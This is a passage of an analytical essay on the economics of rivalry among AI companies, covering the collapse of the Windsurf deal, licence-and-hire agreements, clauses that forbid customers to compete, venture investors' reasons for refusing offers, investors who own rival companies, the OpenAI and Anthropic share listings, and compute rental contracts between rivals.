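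Microsoft had little reason to concede this. Up to $20bn of promised investment in OpenAI already depended on Microsoft approving the restructuring, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft increasingly mistrust each other as tensions rise*, so OpenAI had more important things to ask for.

On 11 July 2025 OpenAI confirmed that its exclusivity period had expired, which left Windsurf free to deal with other buyers, including Google. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* attributes OpenAI's failure to complete the purchase in two months partly to Microsoft's rights. Those rights do seem to be only part of the explanation. The dispute over them was still unresolved in mid-June, but Windsurf's founders may also have preferred Google's offer once they could consider it.

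### How Google paid for Windsurf's founders

Google announced its own deal the same day. It reportedly paid $2.4bn without taking shares in Windsurf or control of it (TechTalks' *Google’s reaps the rewards as OpenAI’s deal to acquire Windsurf collapses*, 2025). Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of their researchers joined Google DeepMind. The money covered their pay over several years and a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology (The Decoder's *OpenAI loses out as Google hires Windsurf's CEO and top talent*). Most of the 250 employees did not go with them (*Windsurf CEO Joins Google as OpenAI Acquisition Collapses*).

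In a licence-and-hire deal like this one, the buyer pays the start-up and the people it hires separately. Suppose a large company spends $1bn, half on the licence and half on 30 people it wants to hire. The start-up can pay out the $500m licence fee to its shareholders, who are mainly founders and investors. The 30 hires receive the other $500m directly, usually on condition that they stay for some years. If the remaining employees own 10% of the start-up, they get at most $50m, compared with $100m in an ordinary purchase at the same price. Employees who joined recently may get nothing, because start-ups normally give employees their shares gradually. The remaining employees also work for a company that has just lost its leaders.

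Three days after Google's deal, Cognition agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf, including its product, brand and customers. It promised that every employee would share in the proceeds, including those whose shares had not yet vested. Cognition also announced that Windsurf had full access to the latest Claude models again. Anthropic had been short of compute only a few weeks earlier, so the quick return of access supports Kaplan's statement that Anthropic had cut it mainly because it expected OpenAI to buy Windsurf.

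Google could have bought all of Windsurf, but a purchase of that size would normally have to go through US merger review, while job offers and a non-exclusive licence usually don't. Skipping review saves time, which matters when a model can become outdated within months. The buyer also avoids taking on staff, customers and debts it does not want. In exchange, Google gave up exclusive use of the technology, which Windsurf could license to others, and the business itself, which went to Cognition.

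Such a deal can also be easier for the decision-makers to agree on than a merger, because they only have to price one team and one licence, not the rest of the company. The founders get well-paid jobs and the investors get cash, while the employees who lose most generally have no vote.

Microsoft and Google had both made such deals the year before. In March 2024 Microsoft reportedly paid about $650m to license the models of the chatbot start-up Inflection, and hired most of its staff, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. That August Google reportedly paid about $2.7bn for a licence from Character.AI, another chatbot company, and rehired its founder Noam Shazeer, who had left in 2021.

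Regulators can still examine a deal that avoids a formal purchase. In September 2024 Britain's CMA decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, because Microsoft had taken on the team and its know-how along with the licence. It cleared the deal because Inflection had not been a strong competitor. The European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger, but Inflection's sales were too small to trigger an automatic review, and the national authorities that had asked the Commission to review it withdrew their requests.

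### Anthropic ends OpenAI's own access

Anthropic revoked OpenAI's own API access to Claude on 29 July 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model*, less than three weeks after the sale of Windsurf to OpenAI fell through. Wired broke the story on 1 August. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing it with its own models on coding, writing and safety.

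Anthropic's spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, said that OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service" (Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*). OpenAI replied that its actions were "industry standard" and called the decision to revoke its access disappointing. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, and the two companies were testing each other's models for safety that summer.

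The companies may have been talking about different activities. An engineer who has Claude write part of OpenAI's software is using it to build a competing product. A colleague who gives Claude and GPT-5 the same hundred problems and counts the correct answers is only measuring it, although OpenAI may learn from the results what to improve. If OpenAI was only measuring Claude, Anthropic's exception should have left it with most of what it needed. Neither company has published the usage records that would show how much OpenAI used Claude to write its software.

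### The terms that forbid competition

Anthropic relied on a clause that is still in its standard contract. In the version in force in November 2026, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Its main competitors have similar clauses:

- OpenAI's services agreement, in a version from June 2025, bars customers from using its models' output to develop AI models "that compete with OpenAI’s products and services", apart from some permitted exceptions. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) still refer to that agreement.
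- Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, in a version from April 2025, forbid using the service "to develop models that compete with the Services". Google's terms still barred this in 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*.
- xAI's *Terms of Service*, in a version that SpaceX replaced in October 2026, ruled out helping to develop anything "similar to or competitive with any Service".

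Google's and OpenAI's clauses cover competing models, while Anthropic's and xAI's also cover competing products. A start-up that builds a coding assistant on Claude competes with Claude Code even if it never trains a model, so on a literal reading Anthropic could object to many of its own customers. Anthropic clearly doesn't apply the clause that way to Cursor, but customers have to rely on it choosing not to.

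The standard contract gives customers little protection if that restraint ends. Anthropic can terminate for any reason with 30 days' notice, and can suspend access sooner if it reasonably believes a customer is breaking the rules. A customer cannot claim lost profits, and most other claims cannot exceed the fees it paid over the previous 12 months. A start-up that had paid $5m in those 12 months and lost $30m of business after a wrongful termination could recover $5m at most. Large customers can negotiate better terms, as Cursor did with OpenAI.

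### Protection for the seller, risk for the customer

An AI company has a good reason to want such clauses. If it spends $1bn developing a model and a rival can copy half of the improvement by collecting $10m worth of answers, the rival can charge less and the first company may never recover its costs. Musk's testimony about xAI suggests that such distillation does happen between leading American companies. A coding tool would be a particularly good place to collect data, since its owner can see both the model's answers and whether programmers keep them.

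However, cutting off a known customer is a fairly weak defence against distillation. Someone determined to copy a model can open accounts under other names, and a rival that pays under its own name is the easiest to watch. Anthropic could have forbidden OpenAI to train on Claude's answers and monitored Windsurf's use. Kaplan did not mention copying when he publicly explained the decision. He objected to having OpenAI as a customer, which is an ordinary commercial preference.

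Customers cannot know in advance who will count as a competitor. When Windsurf's founders began building on other companies' models, Anthropic did not sell a coding tool. By mid-2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI did. Their customers faced a problem like the one Arm's licensees had feared from Nvidia, though a milder one because customers could switch models fairly easily. They protect themselves by offering several models and sometimes by training their own, though training a model costs money and gives the model companies another competitor.

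### OpenAI, SpaceX and Cursor

After turning OpenAI down, Cursor's maker, Anysphere, became much more valuable. Investors valued it at $9bn in 2025, and in June 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy it for $60bn in shares. SpaceX completed the purchase in August, and on 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the last day, which it said was the longest notice its contract allowed. Cursor would not get OpenAI's next model, Astra.

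OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI's contract with Cursor also gave it only a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, so it had to decide before it could see how SpaceX would behave.

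Musk replied that he "couldn't care less" (The Express Tribune (2026), *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*), but Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said the two companies were trying to resolve the matter. He put OpenAI's share of Cursor's AI traffic at only 5% (Hart (2026), *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Model Supply After SpaceX's $60 Billion Acquisition*). If that is right, Cursor had already made itself much less vulnerable to a cutoff than Windsurf had been.

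OpenAI also had a commercial motive, since Cursor competes with its own coding tool, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the decision "turns model access into a competitive instrument". OpenAI's advice to Cursor's users gives this some support. It said they could install Codex inside Cursor, or use OpenAI's models there through their own accounts with OpenAI, Amazon or Microsoft (OpenAI's help page). OpenAI would keep those programmers as customers without Cursor as the middleman. But the arrangement would also make large-scale copying harder, because SpaceX could no longer send requests through one big account. Mistrust and commercial advantage were both reasons for the decision, so it is not evidence of which mattered more.

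Price can also be a motive for refusing access. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked some outside coding tools that subscribers had been using with Claude. One developer quoted in AI Hackers' *Anthropic ToS changes 2025* said a month of heavy use under a subscription could easily have cost more than $1,000 at API prices. The block meant that users of those tools had to pay for what they used or switch to Claude Code, so Anthropic had reason to block the tools even if it did not fear copying.

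Anthropic treated Cursor differently from Windsurf. Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company planned to provide more compute for Claude in Cursor. Like OpenAI, SpaceX competes with Anthropic, and it already owned Cursor, whereas OpenAI had only agreed to buy Windsurf. But Anthropic was renting computing power from SpaceX and had no such arrangement with OpenAI. It could also win over programmers who had been using OpenAI's models in Cursor.

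## Investors who expect one company to win

Google's deal with Windsurf gave the start-up's investors cash. Earlier in 2025, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and Thinking Machines Lab, two AI start-ups with no products, had turned down offers from Meta. They had raised billions of dollars from venture funds, which buy shares in young companies on behalf of pension funds, universities and other investors. Because of how these funds make money, many reasonable offers look too low to them.

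### Why a fund refuses to take its money back

Most venture investments lose money. Correlation Ventures, an American fund, studied more than 21,000 financings from 2004 to 2013 and found that about 65% returned less than they cost and only 4% returned ten times their cost or more. Suppose a fund puts $10m into each of 20 companies. Twelve fail completely, seven repay the $10m, and one returns $600m. The fund has turned $200m into $670m, but would have got back only $70m without the one success. Each failure loses the fund at most $10m, whereas selling the successful company early, for the $10m invested, would have meant missing out on $590m.

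Suppose a buyer offers exactly what the fund last paid for its shares, or 1 times its investment. The fund thinks that if the company stays independent, it has a 10% chance of returning 20 times the investment and will otherwise return nothing. The average return is 2 times the investment, twice the offer, so the fund refuses. This leaves it with a 90% chance of losing its whole investment, but a fund that makes many such bets can accept that risk.

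Whether the fund should sell depends on how long it would otherwise have to wait. Doubling its money in three years is a return of 26% a year, but doubling it in ten years is only 7%, and the fund could probably do better by selling and investing elsewhere. The decision also depends on whether the 10% estimate is right. The fund should sell if the real chance is below 5%, and nobody can tell 5% from 10% by looking at a company with no sales. If thirty start-ups are competing for a prize that only one can win, their chances cannot average more than 3.3%. If the investors in each start-up assume 10%, they will all hold out, although most of them would do better to sell.

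Founders face the same odds as their investors but have much less protection if the company fails. Someone whose whole fortune is in one company would usually prefer a certain $1bn to a 10% chance of $20bn, because the first billion would change their life more than the next nineteen. On money alone, founders should be more willing to sell than their investors.

### Who gets paid first in a sale

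Venture funds usually buy preferred shares, which carry a liquidation preference. When the company is sold, the investors can either take back their investment before anyone else is paid, or give up that right and take their percentage of the price like ordinary shareholders. Suppose investors have put $3bn into a company and own 20% of it. If it sells for $3.5bn, they take $3bn first, leaving $0.5bn for the founders and employees who own the other 80%.

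| Sale price | Investors receive | Everyone else receives |
|---|---|---|
| $3.5bn | $3bn | $0.5bn |
| $10bn | $3bn | $7bn |
| $15bn | $3bn | $12bn |
| $20bn | $4bn | $16bn |

At any sale price between $3bn and $15bn, the investors receive the same amount, so they have no reason to bargain for $10bn instead of $4bn. They gain only from a price above $15bn, the valuation at which they bought. The founders and employees gain from every dollar above $3bn but can end up with almost nothing if the price is low. The people who run the company are therefore likely to reject a low offer, even if its investors would be glad to get their money back. Licence-and-hire deals partly avoid this problem because the buyer directly pays the people it hires.

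### Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, half a year after helping to dismiss Altman. The following month he founded SSI with Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. SSI planned to build a safe superintelligence, an AI that could do everything people can without threatening them, and to sell nothing before then. It raised $1bn in September 2024 at a valuation of about $5bn, when it had ten employees, and another $2bn in April 2025 at a valuation of $32bn, according to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026).

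Meta offered to buy SSI around the time of the second round. Sutskever refused, and Gross left for Meta at the end of June. Sutskever wrote that the interest was flattering but SSI wanted to see its work through. He said SSI had the compute and the team to do so. In a podcast interview that November, he said Gross had "in some sense said yes" to Meta and that nobody else from SSI had joined Meta.

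Meta's price has never become public. If it was $32bn, the newest investors would only have got their money back, as in the example above. The first investors would have made about six times their money in seven months, assuming that both valuations included the new investment. Shareholders in the same start-up can therefore see a bid very differently. SSI has not disclosed how it divides its votes, but Sutskever described the refusal as his own decision.

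Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines in early 2025. By July it had raised $2bn at a valuation of $12bn, with about 50 employees and no product. The Wall Street Journal reported that Mark Zuckerberg proposed buying the company and that, when Murati declined, Meta approached more than a dozen of her staff. One co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, reportedly turned down a package that could have been worth $1.5bn over six years. Meta called that description of the package "inaccurate and ridiculous". Murati said little in public about why she didn't sell. She could refuse even if her investors disagreed, because she reportedly had one more vote on the board than all the other directors combined.

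Both start-ups are still independent. In July 2026 Nvidia took a substantial stake in SSI, which said the money would let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Press reports put the investment at $5bn (智东西, 2026, *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？*). SSI still had no revenue, and only 33 people on LinkedIn listed it as their employer. It is unclear how much SSI has raised. The data company PitchBook counted $7bn before Nvidia's investment, but the rounds reported in the press add up to only $3bn. In August Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that a first product might be close.

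Nvidia invested after a rare look at SSI's research. Showing Meta the same research would have been riskier for SSI, because Meta could have used what it learnt in its own models if the talks had failed. Nvidia mainly wants to sell chips, and SSI had until then relied mostly on Google's. A start-up with a secret can therefore find it easier to raise money from a supplier than to agree a price with a competitor.

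Thinking Machines has had a harder time keeping its staff. Tulloch joined Meta after all in October 2025, and two other co-founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026. By November a third of the team had left, according to Стаценко in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*. The company started selling a tool for adapting AI models in October 2025. It released its own first model, Inkling, in July 2026 and admitted that the model was not the best available (Constantin, 2026, *Thinking Machines Inkling*).

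Investors are still interested in Thinking Machines. In September 2026 it was in talks to raise money at a valuation of at least $40bn, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*, and Nvidia was expected to supply about half of a $5bn to $6bn round (Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*). The company was still preparing the round in November. If it closes at $40bn, the investors of July 2025 will have roughly tripled their money, but only on paper, and some of the people they were betting on now work for competitors.

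Meta had more success with Scale AI, which prepares training data. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3bn for 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. The deal valued Scale at about twice its previous valuation, and Scale had an established business whose prospects an investor could estimate. It was much harder to persuade SSI's backers to accept less than a very high figure, because SSI had no sales to compare it with.

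The venture arithmetic alone probably does not explain the two refusals. Murati had the votes to overrule her investors, and Sutskever seems to have decided alone. Gross did what the arithmetic predicts a founder would do, but Sutskever did the opposite, so he presumably cared about something other than money or thought SSI's chances were much better than 10%. The funds mattered mainly because they had agreed to back founders on these terms, and because they and Nvidia were willing to provide more money, since a start-up that can raise another $5bn does not need to sell.

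### The size of the prize

A fund that expects a bigger payoff will hold out even when success is less likely. If the company in the example could return 40 times the investment instead of 20, the fund would do better on average to turn down an offer to return its money, even at a 3% chance of success. AI companies have described extremely large potential payoffs.

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market, the yearly revenue it would collect if it captured the whole market, was more than $30tn. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate*, noted that this is roughly the size of the US economy. Anthropic had reportedly counted all the work that AI models could do, so the market for its legal products, for example, would include the pay of the lawyers they might replace. SpaceX had claimed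 $28.5tn before its listing, $26.5tn of it from AI.

In *Anthropic拟向投资者披露超30万亿美元市场潜力，IPO估值目标约2万亿美元*, 鲍 reports that Anthropic's plans to tell investors its potential market was worth more than $30tn were still under discussion. The article compares that figure with the combined revenue of the 191 technology companies in a broad index of American shares, which was $2.4tn the year before, and with the $190bn to $200bn in revenue that Anthropic expected in 2028, which is less than 1% of $30tn. Uber made a similar claim in 2019, when it put its market at $6tn by counting journeys in private cars and on public transport. Its revenue five years later was $44bn.

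Alex Brunicki, a venture investor, told Nolan that professionals would treat the $30tn as a mission statement and build their own forecasts from contracts and planned products. He also doubted that Anthropic could keep a large share of such a market if companies turned to cheaper, specialised models. Most professionals probably do read the figure as he describes. But a forecast of $200bn in 2028 is already ambitious, and investors have to guess what happens after that.

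Anthropic's filing gives investors some reason to expect one company to take the whole market, which the market's size alone does not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as a plan to have AI build better AI, with a warning that the business will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. An investor who believes a small lead could grow this way will see little value in coming second. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, thought a single winner unlikely, partly because most big institutions will in effect buy shares in all the leading AI companies.

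### Funds that own both companies

The Financial Times reported in October 2024 that OpenAI, which was then raising $6.6bn, had asked its investors not to fund rivals. Reuters named five: Anthropic, xAI, SSI, the search company Perplexity and Glean, which makes search software for businesses. Altman later denied that there was a general ban, in a sworn statement for Musk's lawsuit. He said OpenAI had told investors who received its confidential information that they would lose access to it if they took an active role in a competitor.

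Investors did not follow the request for long. By February 2026, Sequoia Capital, Founders Fund, Iconiq and Insight Partners had all invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia also own shares in both. Nvidia and Microsoft were among seven chip and cloud companies that bought another $26bn of Anthropic's shares when it listed, according to Anthropic (2026).

Common ownership, where the same investor holds shares in competing companies, removes one of the main obstacles to a merger. In the race from the bargaining condition, the prize is $1,000bn and combining adds $100bn. A fund that owns 5% of each company will have $50bn if they stay apart, whichever wins. If they merge, it will have 5% of $1,100bn, or $55bn, so it gains 5% of what combining adds. Its managers don't need an opinion on who would have won. Nor does it matter to them if one company overpays for the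 other, because the fund loses on one holding what it makes on the other.

This works only if the two stakes are equal. Suppose a fund owns 8% of the first company and 2% of the second, and thinks the first has a 65% chance of winning. It expects $59bn if the companies stay apart. In a merger of equals it would get 10% of $550bn, or $55bn, so it would vote against the merger. Amazon is in roughly this position, because it owns a much larger share of Anthropic than of OpenAI. SoftBank, with its huge investment in OpenAI, has even less reason to want a deal generous to Anthropic.

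Matvos and Ostrovsky, in *Cross-Ownership, Returns, and Voting in Mergers* (2008), studied ordinary listed companies and found that mutual funds with shares in the buyer were more likely to vote for a merger if they also had shares in the company it was buying.

### How Uber sold to Didi and Grab

Uber's rivalries in Asia ended much as one would expect from this arithmetic. In 2016 Uber was losing about $1bn a year in China, where it and its larger competitor, Didi, were paying drivers and passengers to use their apps. Investors such as BlackRock and Hillhouse had money in both companies, so they were in effect funding both sides. Bloomberg reported that July that some of Uber's large shareholders were urging it to make peace with Didi. On 1 August Uber agreed to sell its Chinese business to Didi for a stake of about 18% in the company, which also invested $1bn in Uber.

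Uber did the same in Southeast Asia in March 2018, when it sold its business there to Grab for 27.5% of Grab's shares. SoftBank had backed Grab for years, and two months before the sale it had become one of Uber's largest shareholders. Rajeev Misra, a SoftBank executive who was joining Uber's board, had said publicly that Uber would make money sooner by concentrating on markets such as the United States, Europe and Latin America.

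Passengers paid for part of the gain. Singapore's competition authority found that fares rose by 10% to 15% after the Grab deal and fined the two companies a total of S$13m. The companies had completed the sale without the authority's prior approval.

### Why shared investors have not brought AI companies together

Uber's leaders gave up two regions and kept the rest of their company, so they lost little control in the deals. OpenAI and Anthropic sell nearly the same products to nearly the same customers everywhere, and neither has an obvious part of its business to trade away. Either could in principle trade its coding tool for shares in the other, but both regard coding as one of their most important businesses.

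It was also fairly clear that Didi was winning in China. It had most of the market, and Uber could calculate how much each extra month was costing it, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning probably didn't add up to much more than 1. In AI, by contrast, the leading company has changed several times since 2025.

Shared investors in AI also have little power over the people who would have to agree. The shares that Microsoft and Nvidia bought at Anthropic's listing carry no vote. Axios recalled that when Brad Gerstner, an OpenAI investor, asked Altman about revenue, Altman offered to help him find a buyer for his shares. SoftBank had seats on Uber's board, but this difference is only a limited explanation, because Travis Kalanick still controlled Uber when it made the deal with Didi.

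Some of the largest shared investors would lose from a merger because they sell to both companies. Suppose a chip maker owns 2% of each company, and a merger would save the companies $50bn by letting them train one model instead of two. The chip maker's shares would gain $1bn. But if the companies would have spent $30bn of that saving on its chips, and it earns 50 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, it would lose $15bn of profit. Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all have this interest in keeping several AI companies in business.

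Financial investors may also prefer several AI companies to succeed, even though they have no chips to sell. One investor in both companies told Axios that a single dominant AI company would worry them more than competition, especially because government customers need to compare suppliers on price and compliance with their rules. Such an investor might welcome cheaper training but would not want the two companies to merge.

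The most important difference is probably how badly the companies needed money. Uber's investors were tired of paying for losses in Asia. Anthropic had $131bn on hand before it listed, according to Mowshowitz, and OpenAI was still raising billions in November. If investors became unwilling to fund both, the funds that own both would have a much stronger case for a deal. Regulators would also examine a merger of the two leading AI companies far more closely than Singapore could examine a sale that had already happened.

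### What the share listings change

OpenAI and Anthropic spent much of 2026 racing to list their shares. Both saw an advantage in going first, because that company could influence how investors valued the other, according to Daily Sabah. Many advisers expected OpenAI to be first, but Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had filed confidentially with regulators, and OpenAI followed a week later. They needed some of the same banks, and executives at both companies pressed their advisers for information about the other's plans. Some banks had to separate the teams working on each listing to prevent leaks.

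Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November. The company sold them at $83 each, above the expected range (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The listing and the private sale to chip and cloud companies raised $119.5bn, of which about $2bn went to existing shareholders. The first trade, at $111.50, briefly put Anthropic's value above $2tn (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

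OpenAI is still private. In June Altman was reportedly holding out for a valuation of $1tn (Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*), up from the $852bn at which investors had last valued the company (Fortune (2026)). Sarah Friar, the finance chief, told staff in August that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Altman called September 2026 an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). On 4 November Greg Brockman said that OpenAI expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Its valuation has risen while it waits, by almost half between June and November.

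In some ways a listing makes a merger easier. A listed company has to publish audited accounts, so a rival can learn much of what it would otherwise have to request in confidence. A listed company can also pay for an acquisition with shares that the seller can easily value and resell. Preferred shares normally convert to ordinary shares at a listing, which ends their holders' right to be paid first. And as pension funds and index funds buy shares in both companies, more of the shareholders will gain from a deal whichever company would have won.

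But a listing also gives early investors another way to get their money out. Once any waiting period ends, a venture fund that wants cash can sell its Anthropic shares on the stock market without needing someone to buy the whole company. The share price also becomes a minimum that any bidder has to beat, as Yahoo's did in 2008, and it moves a lot. The jump from $83 to $111.50 added about $500bn to Anthropic's value in one morning, five times the gain from combining in the example above. A merger ratio that looked fair before the jump would have looked very unfair to Anthropic's shareholders after it.

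A fall in the share price could instead tempt a bidder. SpaceX sold its shares at $135 in June, and they dropped below $105 at one point in early August. But a bidder for Anthropic could not ask shareholders to replace the board, as Microsoft threatened to do at Yahoo. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust with no financial interest in the company will elect most of the directors, while the founders keep their majority of the votes on most other matters.

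The run-up to a listing is an especially bad time to propose cooperation, because each company is trying to persuade investors that it will beat the other. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was warning about the dangers of the AI race while preparing to list the company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thought his concern was genuine but that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Amodei could fairly answer that staying private while OpenAI raised more money would not have slowed anyone else down, but OpenAI could say the same about Anthropic.

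## Compute: why rivals rent to one another but do not pool

AI companies that compete for the same investors still rent computers to one another. Google supplies Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, while SpaceX, which owns xAI, supplies Anthropic and Google. The largest of these contracts are worth more than $100bn each. Yet no two leading AI companies have announced a jointly owned data centre to train both companies' models.

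### Who rents to whom

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and rents them out through its cloud business. Anthropic is its largest known customer among AI companies. Anthropic expects to pay $125bn to $150bn for more TPUs between 2028 and 2031, on top of the minimum it has promised Google, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). StorageReview's *anthropic signs spacex colossus 1 deal for major claude compute expansion* puts Anthropic's agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom at 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Anthropic also has a deal with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts.

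Much less is public about Google's other two customers. OpenAI began renting from Google's cloud in mid-2025, after Microsoft loosened its exclusivity agreement with OpenAI, and has not published the price. Meta reportedly agreed in August 2025 to pay Google more than $10bn over six years. In February 2026, The Information reported that Meta would also rent Google's TPUs.

In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic badly needed chips. It had planned for its business to grow tenfold in a year, but in the first quarter it was growing at a rate of 80-fold, Dario Amodei said in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Customers were complaining about limits on how much they could use Claude.

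Elon Musk said SpaceX could spare Colossus 1 because it had already moved its training to a newer data centre, Colossus 2. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a different explanation from Bloomberg, which found that SpaceX had struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of delays in the links and mismatched chips. Both explanations may be true, since a company that can't run two sites as one has good reason to train on the better one and rent out the other.

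In June, Anthropic was due to pay $1.25bn a month for about 325,000 chips at the two sites. By October, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026), it had agreed to pay about $3.1bn a month once SpaceX had delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December. The deal grew despite Musk's public attacks on Claude, one of which gave IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) its title.

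| Landlord and tenant | Price | Runs until | Who can leave, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX to Anthropic | About $3.1bn a month at full delivery, up to $120.5bn in all | 2029 | Either side, on 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| SpaceX to Google | $920m a month, about $30bn in all | June 2029 | Either side, on 90 days' notice, after December 2026 |
| Google to Anthropic | At least $121.3bn | July 2033 | Anthropic owes the difference if it spends less |
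| Amazon to Anthropic | At least $110bn | April 2036 | Anthropic, if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right |
| Microsoft to Anthropic | At least $44.9bn | June 2033 | Anthropic, if Microsoft breaches the contract, or for capacity it has not delivered |

Google's contract with SpaceX covers about 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to the filing quoted in *SpaceX has just announced that they have entered into a $920 million* (SmokingJoe, 2026). That works out to about $8,400 a month per chip, compared with about $3,800 for Anthropic in June. Anthropic's chips include older models, such as the H100, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, so Google did not necessarily get a worse deal.

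### Why a rental contract is easier to agree

A company that rents compute from a rival has to agree with it on a price, a quantity and an end date. The two can still disagree about which of them will build the better model, a disagreement that can make a merger impossible under the bargaining condition. They also don't have to make later decisions together, so SpaceX can run its data centre as it chooses while Anthropic decides what to run on the chips it rents there.

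A company that rents out spare capacity also earns money from chips that would otherwise sit idle. Suppose a data centre costs its owner $1bn a month whether or not anyone uses it, and a rival offers $1.25bn a month to rent it. If the rival uses the chips to win customers and this costs the owner $100m a month in lost profit, the owner is still $1.15bn a month better off than if the chips sat idle. If Nvidia had bought Arm, licensing Arm's designs to rivals would have cost it more in lost profit than it earned in fees. Refusing to rent would also do the rival less harm than it seems, since the rival could probably find other chips, though later or at a higher price.

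SpaceX gave the same reason in the prospectus for its share listing. It wrote that renting let it "monetize unused compute capacity" while it could still take the capacity back for its own projects, according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). Its AI business had lost more than $6bn the year before. SpaceX expected to sign more such contracts, and within weeks it had signed one with Google and another with Reflection AI, a smaller AI developer that will pay $150m a month through 2029 (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). In late November Musk said Google wanted more compute (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*).

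Companies that pooled their compute would have to keep agreeing for as long as the pool lasted. They would have to choose sites and chips, decide whose work ran first when both were busy, and settle what a member owed if it used less than its share. Even choosing chips would be awkward, since Google trains on its TPUs, SpaceX trains on Nvidia's chips, and Anthropic spent years writing software that spreads its work over four kinds of chip. A member that wanted to leave could not simply give 90 days' notice, because it would own part of a building that its rival was also using.

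### When pooling saves nothing

Pooling ought to save money when companies are busy at different times. Suppose two companies each need 1 gigawatt of compute while they train a new model and 0.5 gigawatts the rest of the time. If they build separately, they need 2 gigawatts between them. If they share and never train at the same time, 1.5 gigawatts is enough. At $50bn a gigawatt, they save $25bn.

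If both companies instead want to release a model in the same season, both need 1 gigawatt in the same months, so the shared data centre has to supply 2 gigawatts and they save nothing. They could still build 1.5 and take turns, but one of them would have to release its model several months after the other. Each company's half of the saving is $12.5bn, so a company would agree to go second only if it expected the delay to cost less than that. A company that thinks customers will leave for whichever model is best, or that a small lead will grow, will expect the delay to cost far more and will refuse to go second.

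Companies probably also have less spare compute in quiet periods than in this example. Anthropic spent $8.9bn on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Researchers nearly always have more experiments than chips to run them on. When a training run ends or customer demand falls overnight, they can use the free capacity themselves, so a company that is short of compute has little left to lend.

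Pooling could also save capacity in a way that does not depend on the release calendar. Suppose two companies know that customers will need 2 gigawatts in total, but not how that demand will split between them, and each could need anything from 0.5 to 1.5. To be sure of serving its customers, each has to build 1.5 gigawatts, for a total of 3. A pool would need only 2. Racing makes this saving larger because it makes each company's share harder to predict.

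However, to get this saving, the company losing customers would have to hand its chips to the one gaining those customers, and it would want to be paid. That would more or less be a rental contract. Something close to this happened in May 2026, when Anthropic had underestimated its needs and SpaceX had more chips than it could use well for Grok, so SpaceX rented chips to Anthropic. Renting cannot undo the cost of building too much, but it puts idle chips to use, which removes much of the reason for a pool.

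### What the tenant risks

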